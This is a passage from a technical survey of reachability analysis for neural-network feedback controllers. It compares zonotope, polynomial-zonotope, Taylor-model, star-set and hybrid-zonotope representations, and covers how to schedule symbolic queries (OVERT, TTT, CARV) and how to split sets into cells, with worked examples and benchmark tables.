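| Exact range | [−2, 0] | [−3, 0] | yes |
| Concrete, network and plant bounded separately | [−3, 1] | [−6, 1] | no |
| Concrete, exact one-step boxes | [−2, 1] | [−3, 1] | no |
| Symbolic, MILP | [−2, 0] | [−3, 0] | yes |
| Symbolic, linear bounds, slope 0 | [−2, 1] | [−3.17, 1] | no |
| Symbolic, linear bounds, slope 0.5 | [−2, 0.5] | [−3.17, 0] | yes |
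| Symbolic, linear bounds, slope 1 | [−2, 0] | [−3.17, 0] | yes |
| MILP for two steps, then one concrete step | [−2, 0] | [−3, 0] | yes |

The lower limit of −3.17 is looser than the concrete limit of −3. This does not contradict the theorem, because the concrete boxes in that row come from exact one-step bounds rather than the same linear relaxations. The excess comes entirely from the second ReLU, and the limit becomes −3 if the analysis treats that unit as inactive.

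Sidrane and Tumova note that a short symbolic query can give a tighter set than a long one if it starts from a tighter set. At the third step, for example, a two-step query from the concrete box after step 1, using linear bounds with a slope of 0, gives x₁(3) a range of [−3, 1]. The one-step query from the symbolic box after step 2 gives [−3, 0].

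## Set representations that keep dependence from step to step

Concrete analysis loses the dependence between state variables because it stores each reachable set as a box, not because it works one step at a time. With a more expressive shape, step-by-step analysis can carry much of this dependence forward, and it sometimes gives the same result as analyzing the unrolled system.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre and a number of noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. Each state variable equals its value at the centre plus a weighted sum of the symbols, and all the variables share the same symbols. The initial square in the rotation example is the zonotope x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₂. One rotation by 45° turns it into:

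x₁(1) = 0.71s₁ − 0.71s₂

x₂(1) = 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂

Each variable can reach √2, but x₁ does so only when s₂ = −1 and x₂ only when s₂ = 1. The zonotope therefore excludes the corner where both equal √2. The boxes grew because they included corners like this one. A second rotation gives x₁(2) = −s₂ and x₂(2) = s₁, so the set is the original square again. After ten steps its half-width is 1, compared with 32 for the boxes.

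Any linear map works in the same way. If a zonotope describes the states c + Gs, where c is the centre and G holds the coefficients, multiplying by a matrix W gives exactly Wc + WGs. The range of a variable extends on either side of its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The analysis uses these ranges to check a property or bound a nonlinear function, but the next step starts from the coefficients.

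A ReLU whose input can change sign requires a new symbol. The analysis encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, and the symbol gives the position between them. For an input z between −1 and 1, the tightest such enclosure is:

max(z, 0) = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25s₃, for some s₃ between −1 and 1

The moving mass from the previous section starts with x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5s₁ and x₂ = −0.5 + 0.5s₂. After one step:

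x₁(1) = 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂

x₂(1) = −0.75 − 0.25s₁ + 0.25s₂ − 0.25s₃

The next position is the sum of the two, −0.75 + 0.25s₁ + 0.75s₂ − 0.25s₃, which lies between −2 and 0.5. This range is just tight enough to prove that the position does not exceed 0.5, whereas the boxes allowed a position of 1. Linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 on the unrolled system gave the same range, and the parallel lines here also have that slope.

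### Symbols that keep their identity

A zonotope's shape captures the dependence between state variables, but not how the state depends on the control input or on earlier states. To capture that too, the analysis has to track which symbols the state shares with the input and with earlier states. For example, if s₁ and s₂ each range independently over [−1, 1], s₁ − s₁ is always 0, but s₁ − s₂ can be anything from −2 to 2.

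Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, give every symbol a unique label and keep the labels throughout the loop. One of their examples is the system x′ = sin x − u + 0.1w, with x between 0 and 1 and a disturbance w between −1 and 1. The starting set is x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁, and over this set the sine and a small network become:

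sin x = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄

u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂

The shared symbol s₁ partly cancels in the subtraction. With s₅ representing the disturbance, the next state is 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅, which lies between −0.1 and 0.8. If the analysis treated s₁ in the plant and s₁ in the controller as unrelated, the range would be −0.5 to 1.2.

Labels also preserve dependence across time steps. Suppose a controller holds its output u for two steps of the plant, with x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u. Both x(0) and u lie between −1 and 1. Substitution gives x(2) = x(0), so x(2) also lies between −1 and 1. Labelled symbols give this range, but ordinary interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 for x(1) and then −3 to 3 for x(2).

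This makes very short time steps practical. Trapiello and colleagues tested a TORA controller with three layers of 100 neurons that updates once a second. They divided each second into 1,000 plant steps and proved the safety property over all 20,000 steps in 1.5 seconds on a laptop. They could not verify a double pendulum with a larger initial set this way, because the error from the linear enclosures accumulated.

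Labelled symbols also avoid a weakness of forward propagation with separate upper and lower bounds. In the earlier example, p and q were both copies of x(1), which was within 1 of 0.5x(0), and forward propagation gave p − 0.5q an upper bound of 1.75. A symbolic zonotope writes x(1) as 0.5s₁ + s₂. Both copies contain the same error symbol s₂, so p − 0.5q = 0.25s₁ + 0.5s₂, which is at most 0.75.

### Polynomial zonotopes

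An ordinary zonotope can express only linear dependence. If x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁², the states lie on a curve. A zonotope has to replace the square with 0.5 + 0.5s₂, where s₂ is a new symbol, and this turns the curve into a full rectangle. Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of symbols, so they represent the curve exactly.

In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) represent sets using two types of symbol. Dependent symbols can appear in several terms, while independent symbols appear in only one term each and mostly account for approximation errors. To pass a set through the controller, their method finds the range of each neuron's input, fits a quadratic function to the neuron over that range, and adds an interval that covers the remaining error. The resulting set of control inputs contains the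 same dependent symbols as the set of states. The method keeps these shared symbols when it combines the two sets, so it does not pair states with controls that cannot occur together.

The polynotopes of Trapiello and colleagues extend symbolic zonotopes with polynomial terms. A quadratic fits a ReLU much better than a straight line does when the input range is roughly symmetric around 0. For an input between −1 and 1, their quadratic enclosure reduces the coefficient of the error symbol from 0.25 to 0.0625. However, the expressions become longer, because squaring a sum of symbols produces a term for every pair.

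Kochdumper and colleagues tested their method on plants in continuous time. It took 13 seconds on TORA with a ReLU controller, compared with 30 for Sherlock and 2,040 for JuliaReach. They attribute JuliaReach's poor performance to its conversion of Taylor models into zonotopes, which loses dependence. They took the other tools' runtimes from published papers rather than running all the tools on the same computer, so small differences in speed mean little.

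### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval. In reachability analysis, the polynomial is usually a function of the initial state, so it approximates the later state that each initial state leads to.

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) fits a polynomial to samples of the controller's outputs, computes a guaranteed bound on its error, and uses both in a Taylor-model analysis of the plant. On TORA, with initial intervals only 0.01 wide, this analysis continued past 20 control steps. It failed after two when it used only the range of the network's outputs, which omits how they depend on the state.

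Fitting a polynomial to the whole network at once requires sampling its input space, which takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Newer tools such as *POLAR-Express* build the polynomial layer by layer instead. The polynomial with the smallest error for a neuron on its own can produce a larger error later. *POLAR-Express* gives an example with two approximations of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. The first had the narrower error interval, but substituting the neuron's input gave it an error of about ±0.047, compared with ±0.025 for the second.

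A linear map transforms the polynomial part exactly, but the error interval is an ordinary box and suffers from the wrapping effect. An error of ±0.01 in each state variable would grow to ±0.32 after ten rotations by 45°. *POLAR* (2021), the predecessor of *POLAR-Express*, reduces this growth inside the network with symbolic remainders. It stores the original error interval and multiplies together the matrices that act on it, instead of enclosing the transformed error in a new box after each layer. Zonotope methods multiply coefficients in the same way, but *POLAR* does this only for the error.

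Published comparisons differ on which polynomial method is better. Kochdumper and colleagues found polynomial zonotopes faster than *POLAR* on most benchmarks, and attributed the difference to the rapid growth of the error intervals in Taylor models. A year later, *POLAR-Express* reported faster and tighter results than six other tools, including CORA, which implements polynomial zonotopes. Both sets of tests use continuous time, so neither shows which method is better for discrete-time systems.

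### Star sets

A star set also describes states as a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, but its weights can be restricted by any set of linear constraints, instead of each having to lie between −1 and 1. A linear map changes the centre and the vectors but not the constraints (*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, 2023).

Exact analysis splits the star at every unstable ReLU. One piece gets the constraint z ≤ 0 and an output of 0, and the other gets z ≥ 0 and an output of z. For the moving mass, this produces two triangles after one step, one with corners (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), and the other with corners (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, −1). Together they form exactly the reachable triangle. But each piece may split again at the next unstable ReLU, so a network with v neurons can produce up to 2ᵛ pieces in one step.

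The approximate version keeps one star and adds a new variable for the output of each unstable ReLU, as in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). Three linear constraints confine this output to a triangle, which is the same relaxation as letting the switch in a MILP take any value between 0 and 1. For the moving mass, the star therefore gives the exact upper limit of 0 after two steps, while the zonotope gives 0.5. However, finding a range now requires solving a linear program instead of computing a simple sum.

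In 2021, Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with tools including NNV, a verification tool built around star sets. They used NNV's approximate star method and gave each tool up to 12 hours per problem.

| Problem | Steps | NNV | OVERT, computing sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (S1) | 25 | 483 s, not proved | 99 s, proved |
| TORA (T1) | 15 | no result in 12 hours | 232 s, proved |

On the pendulum, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's during the first 20 steps. Later, NNV's sets reached widths of around a million and no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical errors.

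These results are weak evidence about star sets in general. NNV supported only continuous-time plants at the time, so Sidrane and colleagues added discrete-time support. The approximate method should return a single star for each layer, so the nearly two million polytopes on TORA may partly reflect how the combined software handled the sets. Trapiello and colleagues also note that NNV used star sets for the network and CORA for the plant, and lost dependence when it passed sets from one to the other. Neither tool split the initial set, although doing so would have helped both.

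### Hybrid zonotopes

Hybrid zonotopes avoid a growing list of pieces by adding binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the symbols. Each choice of binary values selects one convex piece, so one hybrid zonotope with m binary symbols can describe up to 2ᵐ pieces. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) and a 2022 paper by Zhang and Xu show that hybrid zonotopes can represent any ReLU network exactly.

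With a linear plant, the whole closed loop is then exact too. Zhang and Xu match the symbols in the sets of possible values of Ax and Bu when adding them, so each state stays paired with its own control. Adding the sets without this matching would combine states with controls that belong to other states. Their results for two steps of a double integrator follow, where the error is the relative excess in the size of the last set.

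| Method | Runtime (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 | 0 |
| Separate constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
| Reach-LP | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 | 0.79 |

Constrained zonotopes have equations but no binary symbols, so the method that uses them has to store every piece separately. Both exact methods were fast here, but two steps of a small system hardly test how they scale. In the worst case, the number of symbols in the 2022 method grows exponentially.

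*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks, whose hidden units also receive their own earlier values. One such network models the plant and another models the controller, so the computed sets are exact for the two networks but not for the physical system. The method builds a hybrid zonotope of pairs, each containing an initial state and the state reached from it t steps later.

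The size of this exact set grows with Nₜ, the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps so far. Each unstable unit adds one binary symbol, four continuous symbols and three equations. In a test with two carts joined by springs, Nₜ was 3 at step 2, then 5, 6 and 9 at the next three steps. Nine binary symbols can describe up to 512 pieces, although many may be empty.

Zhang and Xu stress that their method does not unroll the network, but the stored set still contains one binary symbol for each unstable ReLU in every step, just as OVERT's unrolled program contains one switch for each. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region also requires solving a MILP. The hybrid zonotope therefore makes an exact set easy to build and reuse, but much of the search happens when someone queries it. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) notes that hybrid zonotopes so far scale only to small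 networks because these MILPs are hard to solve.

### The price of keeping everything

All of these representations grow as the analysis proceeds. A controller with 300 ReLUs can add 300 symbols to a zonotope each time it runs, and every later step has to process them. Tools therefore merge or drop parts of the description while keeping every reachable state in the set.

| Representation | What accumulates | How tools reduce it |
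|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | symbols for approximation errors | replace the least important with new, independent symbols |
| Polynomial zonotope | symbols and their products | merge small terms or use linear bounds in some layers |
| Taylor model | terms of the polynomial | move high-degree terms into the error interval |
| Star set, exact | pieces | enclose several pieces in a convex hull or a box |
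| Hybrid zonotope | binary symbols | let some take any value from −1 to 1 |

Each reduction loses some dependence. In the moving-mass example, the zonotope after one step has three symbols. Suppose a reduction replaces s₁ with two independent symbols, one for each variable. The terms 0.5s₁ and −0.25s₁ can then no longer cancel, and the upper limit on the next position rises from 0.5 to 1, the same as with boxes. Replacing s₂ this way instead leaves the limit at 0.5, because its two terms have the same sign and never cancel.

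Which symbol to keep thus depends on later steps, but most selection rules use only the current set. In this example, s₁ has coefficients of 0.5 and −0.25 and s₂ has 0.5 and 0.25, so a rule based on size would rank them equally. Trapiello and colleagues drop the symbols that affect the current set least and keep up to 200, which was enough for most of their benchmarks.

Hybrid zonotopes let the user trade speed against accuracy more directly. In the 2026 method, the user limits the number of binary symbols. The algorithm ranks all unstable ReLUs, across layers and time steps, by the area of the triangle that would replace each one. For an input range [lo, hi], this area is |lo| · hi / 2, so a ReLU with range [−1, 1] scores 0.5 and one with range [−0.1, 2] scores 0.1. The highest-ranked ReLUs keep their binary symbols, and triangles replace the rest. Raising the limit never makes the set larger,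 and a limit of at least Nₜ makes it exact. But relaxing a ReLU replaces its binary symbol with a continuous one, so the total number of symbols still grows with the horizon.

### Between concrete and symbolic analysis

The number of symbols kept determines where a zonotope method lies between concrete and symbolic analysis. If the analysis replaces all the symbols with one new symbol per state variable at every step, the set becomes a box and the method is ordinary concrete analysis. If it never drops any, the state at step t has the form

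x(t) = c + Rs + Ge,

where s contains the symbols of the initial set and e contains the symbols for errors and disturbances. The matrix R shows how each final variable depends on the initial state, much like the coefficient matrices from linear bounds on an unrolled system. With a limit on the number of symbols, the analysis loses dependence gradually, whereas OVERT's hybrid-symbolic method loses all of it whenever it restarts from a box.

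These representations also fall between concrete and symbolic analysis in how much computation they need. As in concrete analysis, the work per step does not grow with the horizon if the number of symbols is capped. Backward linear bounds on an unrolled system must pass through all the earlier steps again, but they can adapt each relaxation to the final bound being computed, whereas zonotope analysis must fix its relaxation of each ReLU before it reaches the later steps.

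Papers differ in how they separate concrete from symbolic analysis. Sidrane and colleagues classify NNV as a concrete method because it computes an explicit set at every step, even though a star set can store dependence between variables. *POLAR-Express* instead classifies methods by whether they approximate the function from initial states to later states or only the range of the later states. It places itself in the first group, and NNV and CORA in the second. Methods that use polynomial zonotopes count as range methods under this definition because their symbols need not correspond to the initial state variables, although Kochdumper and colleagues designed their method to preserve the dependence between states and control inputs.

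## Deciding when to run symbolic queries

Concrete boxes can grow too large to prove anything, while a symbolic query over the whole horizon can exceed the available time or memory. Hybrid-symbolic reachability takes several concrete steps, then runs a symbolic query that covers the same steps as one problem. The tighter symbolic box replaces the last concrete box, and the analysis continues from there.

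Suppose the horizon is 25 steps, with symbolic queries at steps 10, 20 and 25. Concrete analysis computes the boxes for steps 1 to 9. The query at step 10 computes its box directly from the initial set. The query at step 20 starts from the box at step 10, and the query at step 25 starts from the box at step 20. Every step has a box, and no query covers more than ten steps.

The placement of symbolic queries affects both the runtime and the tightness of the reachable sets. Sidrane and colleagues chose it by hand in OVERT. Two algorithms from 2024 choose it automatically, TTT based on a time budget and CARV based on the safety property.

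### What a restart loses

Between restarts, a symbolic query keeps all the dependence described in the earlier sections. At a restart, a box replaces the symbolic description, which discards the information about which values of the state variables occur together and which initial state or disturbance led to them. The next query can start from any corner of the box, including corners that the system cannot reach.

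For a linear closed loop x′ = Mx, the loss is easy to calculate. If every query covers k steps and all bounds are exact, a box with half-widths r becomes |Mᵏ|ʲr after j queries. Setting k = 1 gives concrete analysis, and a single query over the whole horizon gives pure symbolic analysis. The 45° rotation, starting from a square with a half-width of 1, gives these results after 12 steps:

| Steps per query | Queries at steps | Half-width after 12 steps |
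|---|---|---|
| 1 | every step | 64 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 12 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 |

Longer queries do not always give a tighter final box, because the timing of restarts can matter more than their number. Two-step queries restart five times without losing precision, because the reachable set is an axis-aligned square at every even step and fills its box exactly. Five-step queries restart only twice, but at the step 5 restart the square is rotated 45 degrees and fills only half of its box.

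### OVERT's hand-set schedules

OVERT's algorithm takes a list of interval lengths. The list 5, 10, 5, for example, places symbolic queries at steps 5, 15 and 20. For an interval of n steps, the algorithm does the following:

1. It bounds the dynamics over the current box, stores these bounds, and computes a one-step box. It does this n − 1 times.
2. It bounds the dynamics over the last of these boxes, for the final step of the interval.
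3. It combines all n sets of bounds into one program and solves it from the box at the start of the interval.
4. It uses the resulting box as the start of the next interval.

A long interval delays the loss from a restart, but it also gives the concrete boxes more time to grow, which loosens the bounds the symbolic query takes from them.

Sidrane and colleagues used a different schedule for each type of system:

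| System | Horizon | Symbolic queries at steps | Gain over concrete analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | needed for the proof |
| TORA | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | smaller than on the pendulum |
| Car | 10 | 5, 10 | smaller than on the pendulum |
| Cruise control | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | modest |

On the pendulum, only the hybrid boxes were tight enough to prove the limit on the angle, and they did so for both controllers. For the larger controller, S2, which has two layers of 50 neurons, the concrete analysis took under 4 minutes and the hybrid analysis just under 12. The hybrid run used 22 one-step queries and three symbolic queries, two over ten steps and one over five. The symbolic queries therefore accounted for most of the time, but the run could not have proved the limit without them.

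The gains were smaller on TORA and the car, partly because the researchers had to restart more often to keep the programs small enough to solve. The size of the gain also depends on how error is measured. On the car with the smallest controller, Sidrane and Tumova later found that OVERT's schedule reduced total error by 87% when measured by volume but only 30% by radius.

Sidrane and colleagues attribute the modest gain for cruise control to inherent properties of the closed loop. Judging by the equations, these may include how the car in front moves. Its position, speed and acceleration make up half of the six state variables, and the controller does not affect them. Its position rises with its speed, and its speed with its acceleration. Without a very small drag term, raising any of these variables would never lower another at the next step, so boxes would not grow through wrapping. The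 pendulum's controller, by contrast, counteracts both the angle and the velocity.

The cruise-control property also shows why the choice of quantity to bound matters. The following car must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its speed. Separate ranges for the two positions and the speed can seem to violate this even when the property holds, because the smallest lead position, the largest following position and the highest speed may not occur together. Sidrane and colleagues therefore also plotted the range of the gap minus 1.4 times the speed, which stayed above 10.

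Restarts can also shorten feasibility checks, which test for unsafe states without computing a set. OVERT includes an algorithm that does this by occasionally replacing the checks' starting set with a symbolic box. Sidrane and colleagues did not need it for their benchmarks because the plain checks ran fast enough.

### TTT and the time budget

To set a schedule by hand, the user has to know in advance how long a query the solver can handle. TTT, the algorithm by Sidrane and Tumova, determines this during the run. The user gives it a horizon and an approximate time budget, and it works in two phases.

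In the search phase, TTT runs a symbolic query from the initial set to each successive step and keeps the resulting box. None of these queries involves a restart, so the early boxes are as tight as pure symbolic analysis can make them. This matters because an early error affects every later step.

After each query, TTT estimates whether it can afford a longer one. It divides each query's runtime by the number of steps and takes the largest result so far, c. If the last query covered d steps and the horizon is n, the estimated remaining cost is

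c(d + 1) + c(n − d − 1) = cn.

The first term is for the next search query, and the second is for finishing the horizon afterwards. If c is 2 seconds and n is 25, TTT continues the search when more than 50 seconds remain, whatever the current depth. As the search goes on, the remaining budget shrinks and c tends to rise, so the condition eventually fails.

In the jump phase, TTT covers the remaining steps with queries no longer than the longest one it could complete during the search. Suppose the search reached step 8 of 25, which leaves 17 steps. TTT divides these into three nearly equal jumps of 6, 6 and 5 steps. Two jumps of eight steps would leave a single step at the end, and a one-step query tends to give a loose final box.

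The runtime estimate assumes that two five-step queries take as long as one ten-step query, which is often wrong for MILPs. TTT compensates by updating c after every query and stopping slow solves early. Stopping early is safe because the boxes use dual bounds. An early stop in the search phase triggers the jump phase, and an early stop during the jump phase shortens the next jump by one step. Runs can still exceed the time budget when the solver needs extra time to find a usable bound.

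The results for the two car controllers, with one layer of 100 neurons (C1) and one of 200 (C2), are:

| Problem | Method | Error by volume | Error by radius | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | concrete | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10.3 |
| C1 | OVERT's schedule | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 |
| C1 | TTT | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 |
| C2 | concrete | 37.9 | 1.85 | 11.1 |
| C2 | OVERT's schedule | 5.29 | 1.30 | 378 |
| C2 | TTT | 4.43 | 1.29 | 131 |

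TTT was about three times faster than OVERT's hand-set schedule on both problems and slightly tighter. The error measure favours TTT because it adds up the sizes of the boxes at all steps, and TTT's search phase computes a symbolic box at every early step where OVERT's schedule has only concrete ones. The speed is more surprising, because TTT runs more symbolic queries. It is likely faster because its search queries start from the initial set, which is very small on this benchmark and probably leaves few ReLUs unstable, whereas OVERT's second query starts from a box that has already grown for five steps. The early stops may also have saved time.

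TTT saved less time elsewhere. On the pendulum, it was 21% faster than OVERT's hand-set schedule and had less error, and on TORA it was 24% faster with about the same error. When TTT was allowed to run longer than OVERT's schedule on the pendulum, it reduced the error by 40%.

These comparisons somewhat favor TTT, because Sidrane and Tumova ran it with several budgets and selected runs that were faster than the hand-set schedule and about as tight or tighter. Someone with a new system would not know which budget to choose. But OVERT's times exclude the earlier runs its designers used to find a good schedule.

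### Why more time can give looser sets

With an unlimited budget, TTT never leaves the search phase, so it returns the pure symbolic sets. Chen and colleagues proved that no hybrid schedule can improve on these sets with the same separable bounding method. However, increasing a finite budget does not guarantee a smaller error. Sidrane and Tumova found that the error generally fell as the budget rose, but not always.

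The rotation example shows how this can happen. Take a horizon of 12 steps, exact bounds, and concrete boxes between the jumps:

- **Search to step 4:** Eight steps remain, and TTT covers them in two jumps of four. The queries end at steps 4, 8 and 12, and the final half-width is 1. Over all 12 steps, the total area of the boxes is 2 times the smallest possible.
- **Search to step 5:** Seven steps remain, and TTT covers them in jumps of four and three. The queries end at steps 5, 9 and 12, and the final half-width is 2. The total area is 3 times the smallest possible.

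The larger budget moves the restarts from steps 4 and 8, where the set fills its box, to steps 5 and 9, where it does not. TTT cannot avoid this because it places restarts based only on solving time, not on the shape of the set.

### CARV and refinement at the constraints

TTT is designed to make every box tight, but even a very loose box is enough to prove safety if no unsafe state is nearby. Rober and How based constraint-aware refinement for verification (CARV) on this observation.

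CARV computes concrete boxes by default and checks each one against the safety constraints. If a box overlaps the unsafe set, CARV tries to replace it with a tighter symbolic one. It searches backward for a symbolic box, starting two steps before the conflict, and runs a query from that box. If the conflict remains, it tries a longer query from an older symbolic box. The user sets the maximum query length.

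If CARV reaches the maximum length without finding a symbolic box to start from, it builds a chain of queries from the initial set to the conflict. For a conflict at step 35 and a maximum of ten steps, the chain runs from the initial set to step 5, then to steps 15, 25 and 35. Only the first query is shorter than the maximum. If the new box still overlaps the unsafe set, CARV stops without a proof. Otherwise it continues with concrete steps from the new box.

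In the moving-mass example, a limit of 0.5 on the position from step 2 onwards would lead CARV to run one two-step query, which is enough for the proof if its bounds are tight. If the position only had to stay below 1.5, CARV would never run a symbolic query.

Rober and How tested CARV on a double integrator over 30 steps and on a ground robot over 52. The robot moves at constant speed and is steered by a network with three hidden layers. It must pass two round obstacles on its way to a goal. All methods used CROWN to calculate bounds, so the comparison isolates how each method refines its sets. For the robot, the fixed schedule placed a symbolic query at every tenth step, and CARV's queries could cover at most ten steps.

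| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the initial set into cells | 20.79 s, proved | 540.10 s, proved |
| Pure symbolic | 29.42 s, proved | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule | 1.77 s, not proved | 9.71 s, not proved |
| CARV | 3.11 s, proved | 9.32 s, proved |

On the robot, CARV found the proof in about the time the fixed schedule took to fail. CARV used only concrete boxes until step 35, when one overlapped the second obstacle. Pure symbolic analysis computed 40 boxes in 390 seconds before it used up the computer's 32 GB of memory. Rober and How estimate that it would have needed 864 seconds for the whole horizon.

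CARV's sets can be very loose far from the obstacles, so a new obstacle there may require a new run, whereas TTT's sets do not depend on the property. Rober and How did not run TTT itself. Their evenly spaced schedule resembles OVERT's, and a schedule tuned to the robot might have found the proof.

Like CARV, the 2026 tool CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, uses symbolic analysis only for sets that fail a concrete check.

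### Why the fixed schedule worked only at one horizon

Rober and How repeated the robot test with symbolic horizons from 6 to 24 steps. Neither the fixed schedule nor CARV found a proof at 6 or 7 steps, and both found one at 8. Only CARV found one at the longer horizons they tried.

They attribute the failures below 8 to the frequent restarts, which let too much wrapping error build up, but give no specific cause for the fixed schedule's failures above 8. One possible explanation is that a longer horizon puts more concrete boxes between queries, and the last of these become loose enough to hit the obstacle.

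One problem with this explanation is that if only one step were critical, some of the longer schedules should have worked by chance. If that step were step 38, for example, a query every 12 steps would restart at step 36, just two steps earlier, whereas the successful schedule would have restarted at step 32.

The difficulty disappears if the robot stays close to the obstacle for several steps. The second obstacle is 3.2 units across and the robot moves 0.2 units per step, so passing it could take around 16 steps. Even eight steps, from 35 to 42, are enough, because every schedule with a horizon between 9 and 24 has at least one concrete box in that stretch that comes eight or more steps after the last restart. With a horizon of 8, concrete boxes come at most seven steps after a restart.

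CARV's results count against the rival explanation that the longer symbolic queries themselves become loose, as linear bounds can over many steps. Rober and How enlarged both obstacles until each method failed. CARV found a proof with up to 0.20 added to each radius when its queries could cover ten steps, and with up to 0.29 added when they could cover 24. No method that uses boxes could have gone beyond 0.33. The longer queries were therefore tighter where the proof depended on them, so the concrete boxes between queries are the more likely cause.

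The fixed schedule also succeeded by a narrow margin at a horizon of 8, since it failed when the radii grew by only 0.002. That horizon seems to have been just long enough to limit the error from restarts and just short enough to limit the error between them. There is no reason to expect the same horizon to work for another robot, or even for another path past the same obstacles. Checking at which steps the boxes hit the obstacle for each horizon would test this explanation.

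CARV depends much less on the setting because it can replace any concrete box that causes a conflict. In these experiments, every maximum length above the smallest successful one also worked, and Rober and How hope to prove that this always holds. The rotation example suggests that it does not. Suppose the only requirement is that x₁ is below 1.5 at step 12. With a maximum length of 4, CARV's chain ends at steps 4, 8 and 12, and the final half-width of 1 proves the property. With a maximum of 5, the chain ends at steps 2, 7 and 12, and the proof fails because the final half-width is 2. A general result would need a further condition on the system or a different way of placing the chain.

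### Training the controller so that concrete boxes suffice

The opposite strategy is to keep the analysis simple and change the controller. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) trains networks whose concrete boxes are tight enough for a proof without symbolic queries.

Two networks that control a system identically can differ in how tightly a tool can bound them. In the rotation example, the network computes its output z as max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0). At the first step, z lies between −1.41 and 1.41, so both ReLUs are unstable. If their lower bounds have slope 0.5, CROWN's upper bound on the output is 2.12, while the true maximum is 1.41. A network that computes max(z + 2, 0) − 2 gives the same output over this range, but its ReLU is always active, so CROWN's bound is exact.

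The training procedure searches for such networks automatically. In each round, it computes the boxes for the whole horizon with one-step CROWN bounds. The sides of the boxes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so the procedure can calculate how each weight affects them. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of penalties, which can include:

- the distance from the centre of each box to the goal
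- the overlap between the boxes and the obstacles
- the total volume of the boxes
- the change from one box to the next late in the run

The volume penalty is the part aimed at the analysis itself. One test compared two controllers for a wheeled robot, trained with weights of 4 and 0.05 on this penalty. Their sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the controller trained with the larger weight had much tighter boxes. Getting similarly tight boxes for the other would have required a slower method, such as symbolic analysis.

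In another test, the robot had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal within 24 steps. A linear controller avoided the obstacles in simulation, but some of the boxes bounding its reachable states overlapped one of them. A network with three hidden layers reached the goal with boxes that stayed clear of both obstacles. The method also worked for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps.

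The penalty on changes between boxes can lead to a proof that holds for all future time steps. In one run, a single concrete step from the box at step 22 produced a box at step 23 that lay entirely inside it, so the robot can never leave the step 22 box. The box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, but the goal region was only 1 unit across in each direction, so the proof shows only that the robot stays near the goal.

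Training with penalties does not guarantee a safe controller. The final boxes still have to pass the usual check, and if they fail, the designer must train again or use a more precise analysis. The approach also does not help when the controller is already trained and cannot be changed.

Training can also make symbolic queries faster. Sidrane and colleagues retrained a TORA controller with three layers of 25 neurons, adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. OVERT then computed the reachable sets significantly faster. They tried this on only one configuration and did not study how the penalty affected the quality of control. OvertPoly also ran faster on a retrained TORA controller. Both results suggest that a designer who can still change the network may gain more from retraining it than from scheduling symbolic queries better.

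## Splitting sets into smaller cells

Splitting the initial set into smaller cells and analyzing each one separately can also tighten the computed sets. Every starting state lies in some cell, so the union of the results contains every reachable state. Each run can use any of the methods described so far, including concrete boxes, which take little compute.

### Why small cells give tighter sets

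The moving mass from the worked example starts with a position between 0 and 1 and a velocity between −1 and 0. Concrete boxes gave an upper limit of 1 instead of 0 on its position after two steps, because they combined the position of a trajectory that starts at x₁ = 1 with the velocity of one that starts at x₁ = 0.

If we cut the range of starting positions in half, no cell contains both of these trajectories. After one step from the lower half, the position is at most 0.5 and the velocity is at most 0. From the upper half, the position is at most 1 and the velocity is at most −0.5. In both cases, the position after two steps is at most 0.5, which is just enough for the proof. With k equal cells, the upper bound on the position after two steps is 1/k.

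Cutting the velocity range instead leaves the limit at 1. However thin the cells are, the one with the highest velocities still contains the starting states (0, 0) and (1, 0), which together produce that limit.

Small cells also tighten the relaxations. Linear bounds on a sine fit more closely over a narrow range of angles, and each ReLU is unstable in a smaller share of the cells.

A set has to be split before the step that introduces the error, because splitting can reduce only the error that later steps add. After one step, the concrete box for the moving mass contains the unreachable corner (1, 0). If we split the box only then, even into a thousand cells, one cell still contains the corner and the limit stays at 1.

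Splitting a set into cells also makes the goal check less strict. A single box passes only if all its trajectories are in the goal at the same step, but separate cells can pass at different steps.

### How many cells it takes

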